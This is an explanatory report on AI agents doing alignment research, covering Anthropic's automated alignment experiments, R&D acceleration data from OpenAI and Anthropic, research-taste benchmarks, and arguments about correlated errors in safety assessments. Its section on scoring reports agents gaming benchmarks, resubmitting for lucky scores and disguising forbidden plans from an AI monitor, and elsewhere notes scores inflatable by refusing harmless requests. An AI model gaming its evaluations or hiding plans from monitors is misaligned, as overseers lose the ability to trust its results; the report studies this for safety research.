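The human proposals came from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

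The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test an idea and revise it. This was a serious handicap under the scoring rule, which gave an idea zero if any one benchmark failed to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability tests. The agents could see such a result and try again, and their final figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements.

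Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference look particularly large because it compares 85%, the average of the agents' best results over several runs, with 20%, the average of all six human ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The experiment shows that agents with quick feedback can outdo experts who have none, but not what those experts could have achieved with the same feedback. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison.

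Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues ran 30 more searches that each began with one of the researchers' proposals, and these did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving each agent in a team a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but the variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. The first study found vague directions useful, but lists of specific ideas written in advance led to worse results during the study's development.

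In both studies, people chose the problem, built the datasets and designed the scoring. But *Import AI* (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, called setting directions the only meaningful human role in the first study. By that account, the second study removed much of the human role. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks instead of improving scores on them, and found that people are still pivotal, especially for coming up with ideas.

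### Audits and larger models

A good benchmark score may not carry over to ordinary conversation, so Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held conversations of one, three or five turns with each model and rated the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (most harmful). The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The audit is better evidence than the benchmarks because the researchers hadn't used it to choose the methods.

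For deception, the improvement was much smaller in the audit than on the benchmarks. In three-turn conversations, the original model's average rating was 7.5, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered it to 5.4, which is within the margin of error of the winner's result. One near the bottom raised it to 8.1, despite slightly improving the benchmark score. The search for better methods therefore helped up to a point, but the later benchmark gains brought no measurable improvement in the audit.

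Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. The agents may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, the small models may have been unable to become much more honest, or the remaining improvement may have been too gradual to detect. They checked only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell which explanation is right. The winning proposal described its target partly in terms of the benchmarks' question types, so some of its final gains may have been specific to those questions.

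The methods did work on larger models. Chen and colleagues applied the deception method to Gemma-2-9B, which is 4.5 times larger than the model the agents had worked on. It again improved the score on the unseen benchmark, and the audit found no loss of safety. For the other failures, the larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size. This is evidence that the methods aren't specific to one network, though nine billion parameters is still small for a language model.

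Two longer experiments used models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, and scored their progress with the audit. The average rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. The agents could have achieved much higher scores by making the models refuse harmless requests. On the smaller model, one rejected method scored 48, compared with 22 for the best accepted one, and was safer on nine of the ten measures. The researchers had expected this and capped unnecessary refusals before the agents started.

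In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data over about 60 hours for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. The best set had around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap in the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In this test, though, the audit was also the score the agent was trying to improve. The result is more encouraging than the first study's failure on Claude Sonnet 4, but it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

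### Harder scores to game

Chen and colleagues designed their scoring to prevent the tricks seen in the first study. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't change one answer at a time to find out whether it was right. The unseen benchmark was stored in a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read.

The agents still tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), according to an AI monitor that read the records of every method, including the agents' written reasoning. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight involved disguising a forbidden plan from the AI that approved the code. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached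 the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a winning method.

This record is much better than those in some other experiments. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents have ten hours to train a small model to score as high as possible on a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that some trained on the test questions or downloaded a model someone else had already tuned. Rules and monitoring probably explain part of the difference, but the 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that current agents are not good enough at finding hacks in other agents' work, which is a reason not to rely on AI monitors alone.

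### The work behind the number

Both studies gave the agents a number that people had good reason to want to improve, which most alignment problems lack. An agent told only to "make the model less deceptive" can't tell which of 150 attempts went best. One of the deception benchmarks uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then applies pressure and counts how often the model contradicts itself. Although no theorem is involved, this count makes the question precise enough to delegate, much as fixing a statement does for a proof.

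People had to check that each score measured the right thing. For each candidate benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 test questions and 25 model responses. They rejected the benchmark if the answer key was wrong or if the model seemed to have misunderstood the question rather than misbehaved. This check serves the same purpose in experiments as checking that a formal statement matches the intended problem.

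Using several benchmarks was also essential. One team worked on a single test of prompt injection and closed 71% of the gap on it. On two related tests, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, by 12% relative to the remaining gap. On a fourth test, in which the model used software tools, it closed 69%. Nobody could have predicted from the first score which of the other scores would improve. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different test, and almost none of the gains carried over to tests they hadn't used.

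Even a good set of benchmarks covers only part of a failure such as dishonesty. The deception tests concern models that lie under pressure. Chen and colleagues note that lying when instructed to is a different mechanism, which the same training may not fix. They deliberately chose an unseen benchmark that tested lying under pressure in new situations. The 82% therefore applies only to that kind of dishonesty and doesn't measure scheming.

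The study also avoided the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, because it used benchmarks to pick the best method and nobody had to judge the agents' arguments. That made the work safer to delegate. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training, such as the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that companies often do.

The half-hour training runs let agents try hundreds of ideas, another advantage that may not last. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each test for them would take much longer. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

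Rare failures are harder still, because failures too rare to show up in a benchmark of 200 questions would leave the agents with nothing to improve. The researchers chose models that scored below 0.9 on every safety benchmark, so they had plenty of bad behaviour to measure. Chen and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities of rare failures accurately enough for agents to work on reducing them. ARC is trying to solve a similar problem from a network's weights, so a good solution to the formal problem could give experimental agents a score they now lack.

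## Which research tasks AI speeds up inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's agents raised alignment scores in a setting that researchers had built for them. Most research at an AI company is messier, and the argument for experiments depends on AI speeding up that work too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured how much of it their agents do.

### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. It covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over during their work, grouped by how long each would probably have taken a person. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

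Better models may not explain the whole rise. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose, for illustration, that agents always succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 5% to 43% of what researchers delegate, overall success rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks as the year went on, which would hide some of the improvement.

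A success rate is also not a speed-up, because someone has to check the agent's work and redo it if it fails. Suppose a task would take a person *T* hours, checking the agent's attempt takes *r* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *q*. On average the person then spends *r* + (1 − *q*)*T* hours, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T}{r+(1-q)\,T}.$$

The success rates below are OpenAI's. The rates for technical questions and for environments come from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The speed-ups are illustrative, calculated as if every task were three hours of work and took half an hour to check.

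| Task | Agent succeeds | Illustrative speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.7 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2.2 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.2 |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% | 1.1 |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 1.1 |

If checking took an hour instead, the last two figures would fall below 1, and delegating would waste time. Real savings could be larger, because a failed attempt may leave useful code and the researcher can do something else while the agent works. They could also be smaller, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports.

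AI speeds up experiments, but unevenly. The weak result for environments matters most for alignment, because Wen and colleagues expect the design of good evaluations to become the bottleneck there. An agent can watch a training run all night, but that doesn't help much if a researcher still has to build the test for whether the training worked.

Agents played a smaller part in coming up with ideas. OpenAI sorted their activity into six phases, from choosing a research direction to communicating results, and found that high-level planning was rare. Writing research and infrastructure code was by far the largest use, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pretraining credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of these researchers had developed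 ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea came from a person but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas behind both models.

### Anthropic's faster progress

In a broader estimate published in September 2026, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how well those models can tell who led a piece of work. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. That extrapolation is fragile because it rests on a few months of growth from almost nothing.

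METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, looked at the results of the research instead of the division of labour. From August to October 2026 it examined Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Its estimate from the benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

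METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people, and that contributions made entirely by AI were still secondary. This is compatible with the 26% figure if a project that Claude led under supervision still needed a lot of human help.

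Other measures of speed at Anthropic are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right about the tasks they had in mind, the company as a whole would not necessarily move 12 times as fast. By the formula for a project's speed-up, AI would have to make about 55% of the work 12 times as fast to double the project's pace.

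Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

The change in results looks smaller at OpenAI. Since August 2025, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year in an outside estimate that starts in late 2024. The periods and index versions differ, so this doesn't show that Anthropic gained more from AI, but it is a reason not to assume that heavy use of agents doubles progress everywhere.

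Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but argues that the details would have given others a roadmap. METR had also seen surveys of self-reported speed-up for each team, which, unlike a single company-wide figure, could help show which kinds of research gain most.

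### The place of theory in these figures

Almost all of this evidence concerns engineering and research on making models more capable. OpenAI's six phases include building datasets and running experiments, but not proving theorems. The main figures on safety research at OpenAI measure how much time people spent on it, not how much AI helped them. Their documented working time on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September through hiring and transfers, and grew fastest after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

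The measurements therefore support half of the argument for experiments. They show that AI speeds up a good deal of empirical work at the companies that build it, but not that it speeds up theory less, because hardly anyone in the sample was doing theory.

METR measured the finished models on well-specified tasks, so its result doesn't show which research tasks AI does well. People at Anthropic may have done quite vague work to produce those models. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and so might overstate how much the models have improved in general.

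Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the answers right or wrong. He reads internal data from OpenAI and Google as showing that agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark-based forecasts suggest, and that the gap is growing. If that is right, it slightly strengthens the case for formal problems. Proving a theorem with a fixed statement is more like a benchmark task than most of what OpenAI's researchers delegate, so benchmark results should better predict how well an AI will do it. But stating the theorem in the first place is a messy task, the kind for which benchmark results are misleading.

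### Computing power, running time and reading

Experiments still take time to run, even when AI writes the code. If each training run takes three days and each new design depends on the last result, five rounds take at least 15 days, even if agents write the code instantly. Running experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on one another, and it uses more computing power.

OpenAI lists computing power as a constraint that could tighten as other bottlenecks disappear. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but researchers had gained both better agents and more computing power, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing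 power. The smaller share for computing power fits the idea that it is scarcer than staff.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments would seriously slow Anthropic within the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived. Anthropic is one of the best-supplied laboratories in the world, so an outside alignment group could run short of computing power much sooner.

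According to Africa, Anthropic favours work in which researchers can run ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a large one. But the results may hold only for weak models, as may have happened with the agents' method on Claude Sonnet 4.

An AI's search for a proof can take a day or more, but it needs no training run and costs little compared with training a large model. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, not counting the computers that ran the experiments. Each of OpenAI's ten summer proofs cost less than that, though this comparison understates the cost of proofs because it leaves out failed attempts. Even so, a theorist with a larger budget can start more proof attempts right away, while an experimenter may have to wait for the current run to finish.

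If computing power becomes the main limit on experiments, further improvements in agents will speed up theory more than experiments. It isn't clear that this has happened yet in alignment, where useful training runs can still take only half an hour.

Somebody also has to read the results of both theoretical and experimental work. In October, each OpenAI researcher ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, or about 46 hours of agent work. A researcher who spent two hours a day reading the output would have less than three minutes for each of those hours. If a proof is machine-checked, a theorist can read only the statement and its definitions. An experimenter has no similar shortcut, because a mistake anywhere in the code or data can spoil the result. Both still have to decide what the result means for real systems.

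Some empirical alignment work would stay slow even with faster coding and more computing power. Africa says that research on debate at Google DeepMind was moving slowly in early 2026, even though the teams were very strong and had access to automation. The researchers ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose verdicts were too strongly correlated, and they needed benchmarks and datasets on which to improve. By contrast, Anthropic's agents had such benchmarks from the start for the ten alignment failures they reduced.

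### Speed-ups among theorists

No one seems to have published figures like OpenAI's for theorists. The nearest substitute is a count of discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public data in August and found that AI had sharply increased the discovery of software vulnerabilities and somewhat increased that of mathematical results, but had not dramatically changed the discovery of optimizations, meaning faster or cheaper ways to do a known task. Optimization resembles the score-driven experiments at which agents are supposed to excel, so this is mild evidence against the view that experiments must gain more from AI than theory does. METR calls its observations very loose, and AI companies may keep their best optimizations secret.

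Ordinary mathematical papers showed even less change. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed a large collection of preprints and found no increase in the number of theorems and lemmas per paper and no fall in errors in theorems since 2022. Both studies came before the autumn, and by December *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

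These counts show that AI can prove far more than it could a year ago. They are little evidence of how much AI speeds up a theorist's weekly work, because most of the famous problems had already been formulated. For alignment theory, the only estimate of how much AI speeds up formalization is still Africa's guess of a doubling. Africa called the quantitative evidence on it "thin" and asked readers to suggest a good benchmark.

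Resolution could supply better evidence, since it already plans to record its researchers' choices. If it also logged the hours they spend stating problems, proving results and checking definitions, other theorists could compare their own gains with OpenAI's figures for experiments.

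## The judgement that remains: choosing problems and weighing evidence

Choosing problems and deciding what a large collection of results implies about a particular AI system are both conceptual research. No proof checker or benchmark can settle whether theorists choose well or what the results imply, and a log of theorists' hours would record only how long they spend choosing. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI does both tasks.

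### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models judge proposals for safety research as experienced researchers do. They built the test at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, in six steps:

1. Collect 93 proposals that researchers had written for four-month projects.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have motivated them, add some written by hand, and keep 45.
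3. Have Opus 4.6 write three new proposals for each question, 135 in all.
4. Ask four safety researchers per question, from a group of ten, to score each proposal from 1 to 5 and state how confident they are.
5. Let the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores.
6. Keep a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal may appear in more than ten pairs.

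This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. A model reads both proposals in a pair and is right if it picks the one the confident researcher preferred. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these labels with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Those scores agreed with 77% of the labels. Agreement was 83% for pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

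These figures describe unusually clear cases. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Afterwards, agreement was clearly higher only for strongly confident judgements, at 68%, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. On most of the proposals, experts had no consensus for a model to match.

Researchers disagreed partly because they were rushed. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and in 17% of disagreements one of them had misread the text. More often, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise (23%), or they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently (21%). Experiments could eventually settle some of the disagreements about techniques, but not how much novelty should count.

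The labels also record what the ten researchers preferred, not which projects would have succeeded, because they judged the proposals without carrying them out. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. All ten came from two organisations in the same research community, so they may agree partly because they share the same beliefs.

In the discussion under the online summary of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling their scores and the models had not. The reply was that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals, but that a good reasoning model should be able to gain at least as much from thinking time as from a staged discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but no other model improved in both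 formats tested.

### How much 92 pairs can show

A model that guessed would be right half the time on average, but its score would vary by luck. The standard deviation of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 0.052,$$

so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range. A single guesser would get at least 55 of the 92 pairs right about 4% of the time. With 19 independent guessers, though, the best would do that well about half the time. Fable 5's improvement with longer reasoning makes pure luck a less likely explanation.

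The pairs are also not independent, because some share a proposal. A model that misjudges one proposal appearing in ten pairs could lose 11 percentage points, which is more than the difference between Fable 5's score and chance. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap and the small number of pairs limit what can be learned from variations on the test.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is better supported. The gap would be about two and a half times its standard error if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, so it is somewhat less certain. The test has too few pairs to detect smaller differences. Distinguishing a judge who is right 65% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time would take several hundred independent pairs.

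Some of the models' errors plausibly came from focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told both researchers and models not to do. The models still gave this a lot of weight when both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this is about three more right answers. On the 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time, much closer to the human figure.

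### Research taste with a score to guide it

AI does much better when someone else has chosen the problem and a score shows which experiments worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems like those AI companies work on. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same separate AI wrote the code for every model, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI.

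Sherburn measured taste as how efficiently a researcher uses experiments, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time has twice the expert's taste. Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempt at each problem, from 24 experts in total. Claude had 2.3 times the experts' taste (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

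According to Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place on this test. Zvi cautions that the test may measure experimental design more than taste, that the writer Gwern sees serious problems with it, and that leaked material may have raised Astra's score. Even so, the contrast with *TASTE*, where no model came close to the human estimate, fits the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. In *TasteVal*, a model that chooses a poor experiment soon gets a poor score and can try something else, but it would get no such signal after choosing a poor problem.

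Another test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), examines how well models choose problems. It gave six models the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure has its own weakness for alignment, because the field may be pursuing the wrong problems, and a model that predicted its publications perfectly would then repeat the mistake.

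Judging results is hard for AI too. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. An AI deciding which of a thousand results matter for safety would need these skills.

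If companies trained a model to agree with experts more often, until it matched the 77%, the model would learn what experts approve of, including any mistakes they share.

### How sound research could support a false verdict

That problem is central to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, in which Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could wrongly convince a company that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI sabotages the work. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI to study the next. Before deploying a new model, the company needs an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming. The argument then goes as follows:

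1. Researchers can't measure this probability directly and have to infer it from stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Deciding how much a stand-in reveals about the new model is a fuzzy task, and people's judgement of it may be systematically wrong.
3. An AI trained on people's approval learns to satisfy that judgement. The errors that remain are therefore mostly ones that reviewers miss.
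4. The assessment has to combine many results whose errors are related. Treating them as independent makes the total look much stronger than it is.
5. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Here the company may deploy the model first.

The first two steps seem hard to dispute. The third depends on how companies train their research agents. An agent that learns only from machine-checked proofs gets no reward for persuading anyone, but it also doesn't learn to judge stand-ins. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may overlook even when the mistakes would be easy to fix.

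One way to train an AI to choose problems and weigh evidence is to train it on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI learns to predict a poor measure. Another way is to split a judgement into easier parts, as debate does. Some of those parts will still need judgement, and existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are related. In a debate about 99 papers, for instance, going with the majority is a bad rule if most of the papers rely on the same flawed method.

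### Three studies with a shared flaw

Suppose that three studies each report that a model is safe, and that a study of this kind is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or once in 1,000. If all the errors come from one flaw that the studies share, they are wrong together, once in 10. The three studies are then worth no more than one.

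The true situation is usually somewhere in between. Let *s* be the chance of a flaw that ruins all three studies, and *q* the chance that a study is wrong for reasons of its own when there is no such flaw. Then

$$P(\text{all three wrong}) = s + (1-s)\,q^3.$$

If the chance of a shared flaw (*s*) is 1% and each study's separate chance of error (*q*) is about 9.1%, each study is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three are wrong together only about one time in 93. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding a hundred more studies with the same possible flaw could not bring the chance that they are all wrong below 1%.

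| How the errors are related (each study wrong 10% of the time) | All three wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 |
| Any two look independent, but when two are wrong the third always is | 1 in 100 |
| A shared flaw causes a tenth of each study's errors | 1 in 93 |
| A shared flaw causes all the errors | 1 in 10 |

The second row illustrates a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that results can be related as a group even when no two of them are. Any two of these studies are both wrong 1% of the time, the same rate as if they were independent, so comparing the studies in pairs would not reveal the link.

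Failures that seemed independent can also become linked suddenly. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages using data from years when house prices had mostly risen, and then many borrowers defaulted at once. In alignment, this could happen if a model learned to influence its own training. Every study that had ruled this out would then fail at the same time.

Researchers can distrust AI-written work in general and still gain false confidence from it, because distrusting each paper separately doesn't correct for errors the papers share. Someone who assumes that each of ten papers has a 30% chance of being wrong, and treats the errors as independent, will put the chance that all ten are wrong at about 1 in 170,000. If distrust instead kept a million AI papers from changing researchers' minds more than a few thousand human ones would, the extra papers might only waste effort.

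Reading only a few key papers would make the links easier to trace, but if an AI selects the papers, people have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an AI condense a large body of research into a few new results. These results would be scored by how well a second AI can predict the conclusions of the original research from them alone. People would then have fewer results to check.

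Anthropic's August study of ten alignment failures shows how such links arise in practice. Claude models devised the training methods, reviewed the code and, in the audit, provoked and rated the bad behaviour. A blind spot common to Claude models could affect all of these steps. The fixed benchmarks and the unseen test were worth including because they provided partly separate evidence. Using models from several companies, as Resolution plans to do, should also help, though less so if those companies trained their models on much of the same text.

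### What a checked proof leaves open

Machine-checked proofs remove one source of error almost completely. Three others remain: the formal statement may not be faithful, its assumptions may not hold for real systems, and the problem may not matter. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that a theorem is useful for safety is

$$P(\text{valid proof}) \times P(\text{faithful}) \times P(\text{assumptions hold}) \times P(\text{problem matters}).$$

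Suppose, with invented figures, that these chances are 90%, 90%, 70% and 50%. Their product is 28%, and checking the proof raises it to 32%. If an AI proof had only a 50% chance of being valid, checking it would double the product from 16% to 32%. In both cases, a better proof checker can't raise the product above 32%, but cutting the risk of false assumptions from 30% to 15% would raise it to 38%.

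Each remaining error needs a different kind of work. People can test whether a statement is faithful by trying it on simple cases and looking for unintended readings, which were common in Aletheia's answers to Erdős's questions. Checking whether the assumptions hold usually takes experiments, for example to test whether the conclusions of real arguments are stable enough for the debate theorems. To decide whether the problem matters, researchers need an argument about how AI might cause harm, and for this they again rely on judgements like those that divided the ten experts in *TASTE*.

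Theorems can share flaws just as experiments can. The debate theorems of 2018, 2025 and 2026 all assume a judge who answers simple questions reliably. If real judges share a mistaken belief, all three remain true, but none protects a company that relies on them. Similarly, a wrong definition in a common Lean library would affect every project that uses it.

Shared assumptions are easier to find in formal work, because a theorem's assumptions are part of its statement. A reader can list the assumptions of ten theorems and see which ones they have in common. In ten experiments, the common assumption may be a habit that nobody wrote down, such as always testing models in short conversations. But the list covers only what the proofs need. It leaves out the belief that a formal definition of honesty captures what people want from an AI, which could be wrong in all ten cases.

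### Problems chosen for their checkability

If AI makes formal problems much easier to solve, researchers may start to choose problems because they can formalise them. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that people supervise badly. Steering includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A theorist with a precise problem can show a funder a proof within weeks, but may have nothing to show after a year spent deciding what "honest" should mean. Experimenters face the same pressure and may prefer to study failures that already have benchmarks.

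Choosing the easier of two equally important problems is reasonable because it reduces more risk per hour. But researchers may gradually start choosing problems for their ease instead of their importance. In alignment this would be harmful because safety usually requires several things to be true at once. The safety case built on debate, for example, needs four claims, and theorems mainly support one of them. A tenth theorem supporting that claim would add little if nobody had tested whether training produces honest debaters, but the field would still look productive if judged by the number of theorems proved.

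Defenders of formal work reply that when a precisely stated problem fails, researchers learn which definition to change. The history of debate supports this. The 2018 theorem explicitly assumed perfect debaters, so when experiments turned up obfuscated arguments, theorists knew which assumption to change. The same experiments would not have forced anyone to revise a vague hope that "arguing helps people find the truth".

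ARC's target of beating sampling exposed faults in cumulant propagation in much the same way. But ARC also offers a separate prize for understanding, which suggests that it doesn't expect a score alone to produce this kind of insight.

The reply is convincing for definitions that someone tests against something outside the mathematics. Experiments with people, not further proofs, revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. A failed proof can show that a definition is inconsistent or too weak, but not that the problem itself is irrelevant. Theorists therefore take a risk when they work for years on a definition without comparing it with trained models or real disputes.

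How long people will have to make these judgements themselves depends on how quickly AI learns to make them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to measure this that doesn't rely on approval. Researchers would give a model the notes and code of a finished research project that it hasn't seen in training, and measure how well it continues the project compared with people. They could test definitions in the same way. For example, they could give the 2025 debate theorem and its known weaknesses to a model whose training ended before October 2026, and see whether it proposes letting a debater object to fragile arguments or only improves the old bound.
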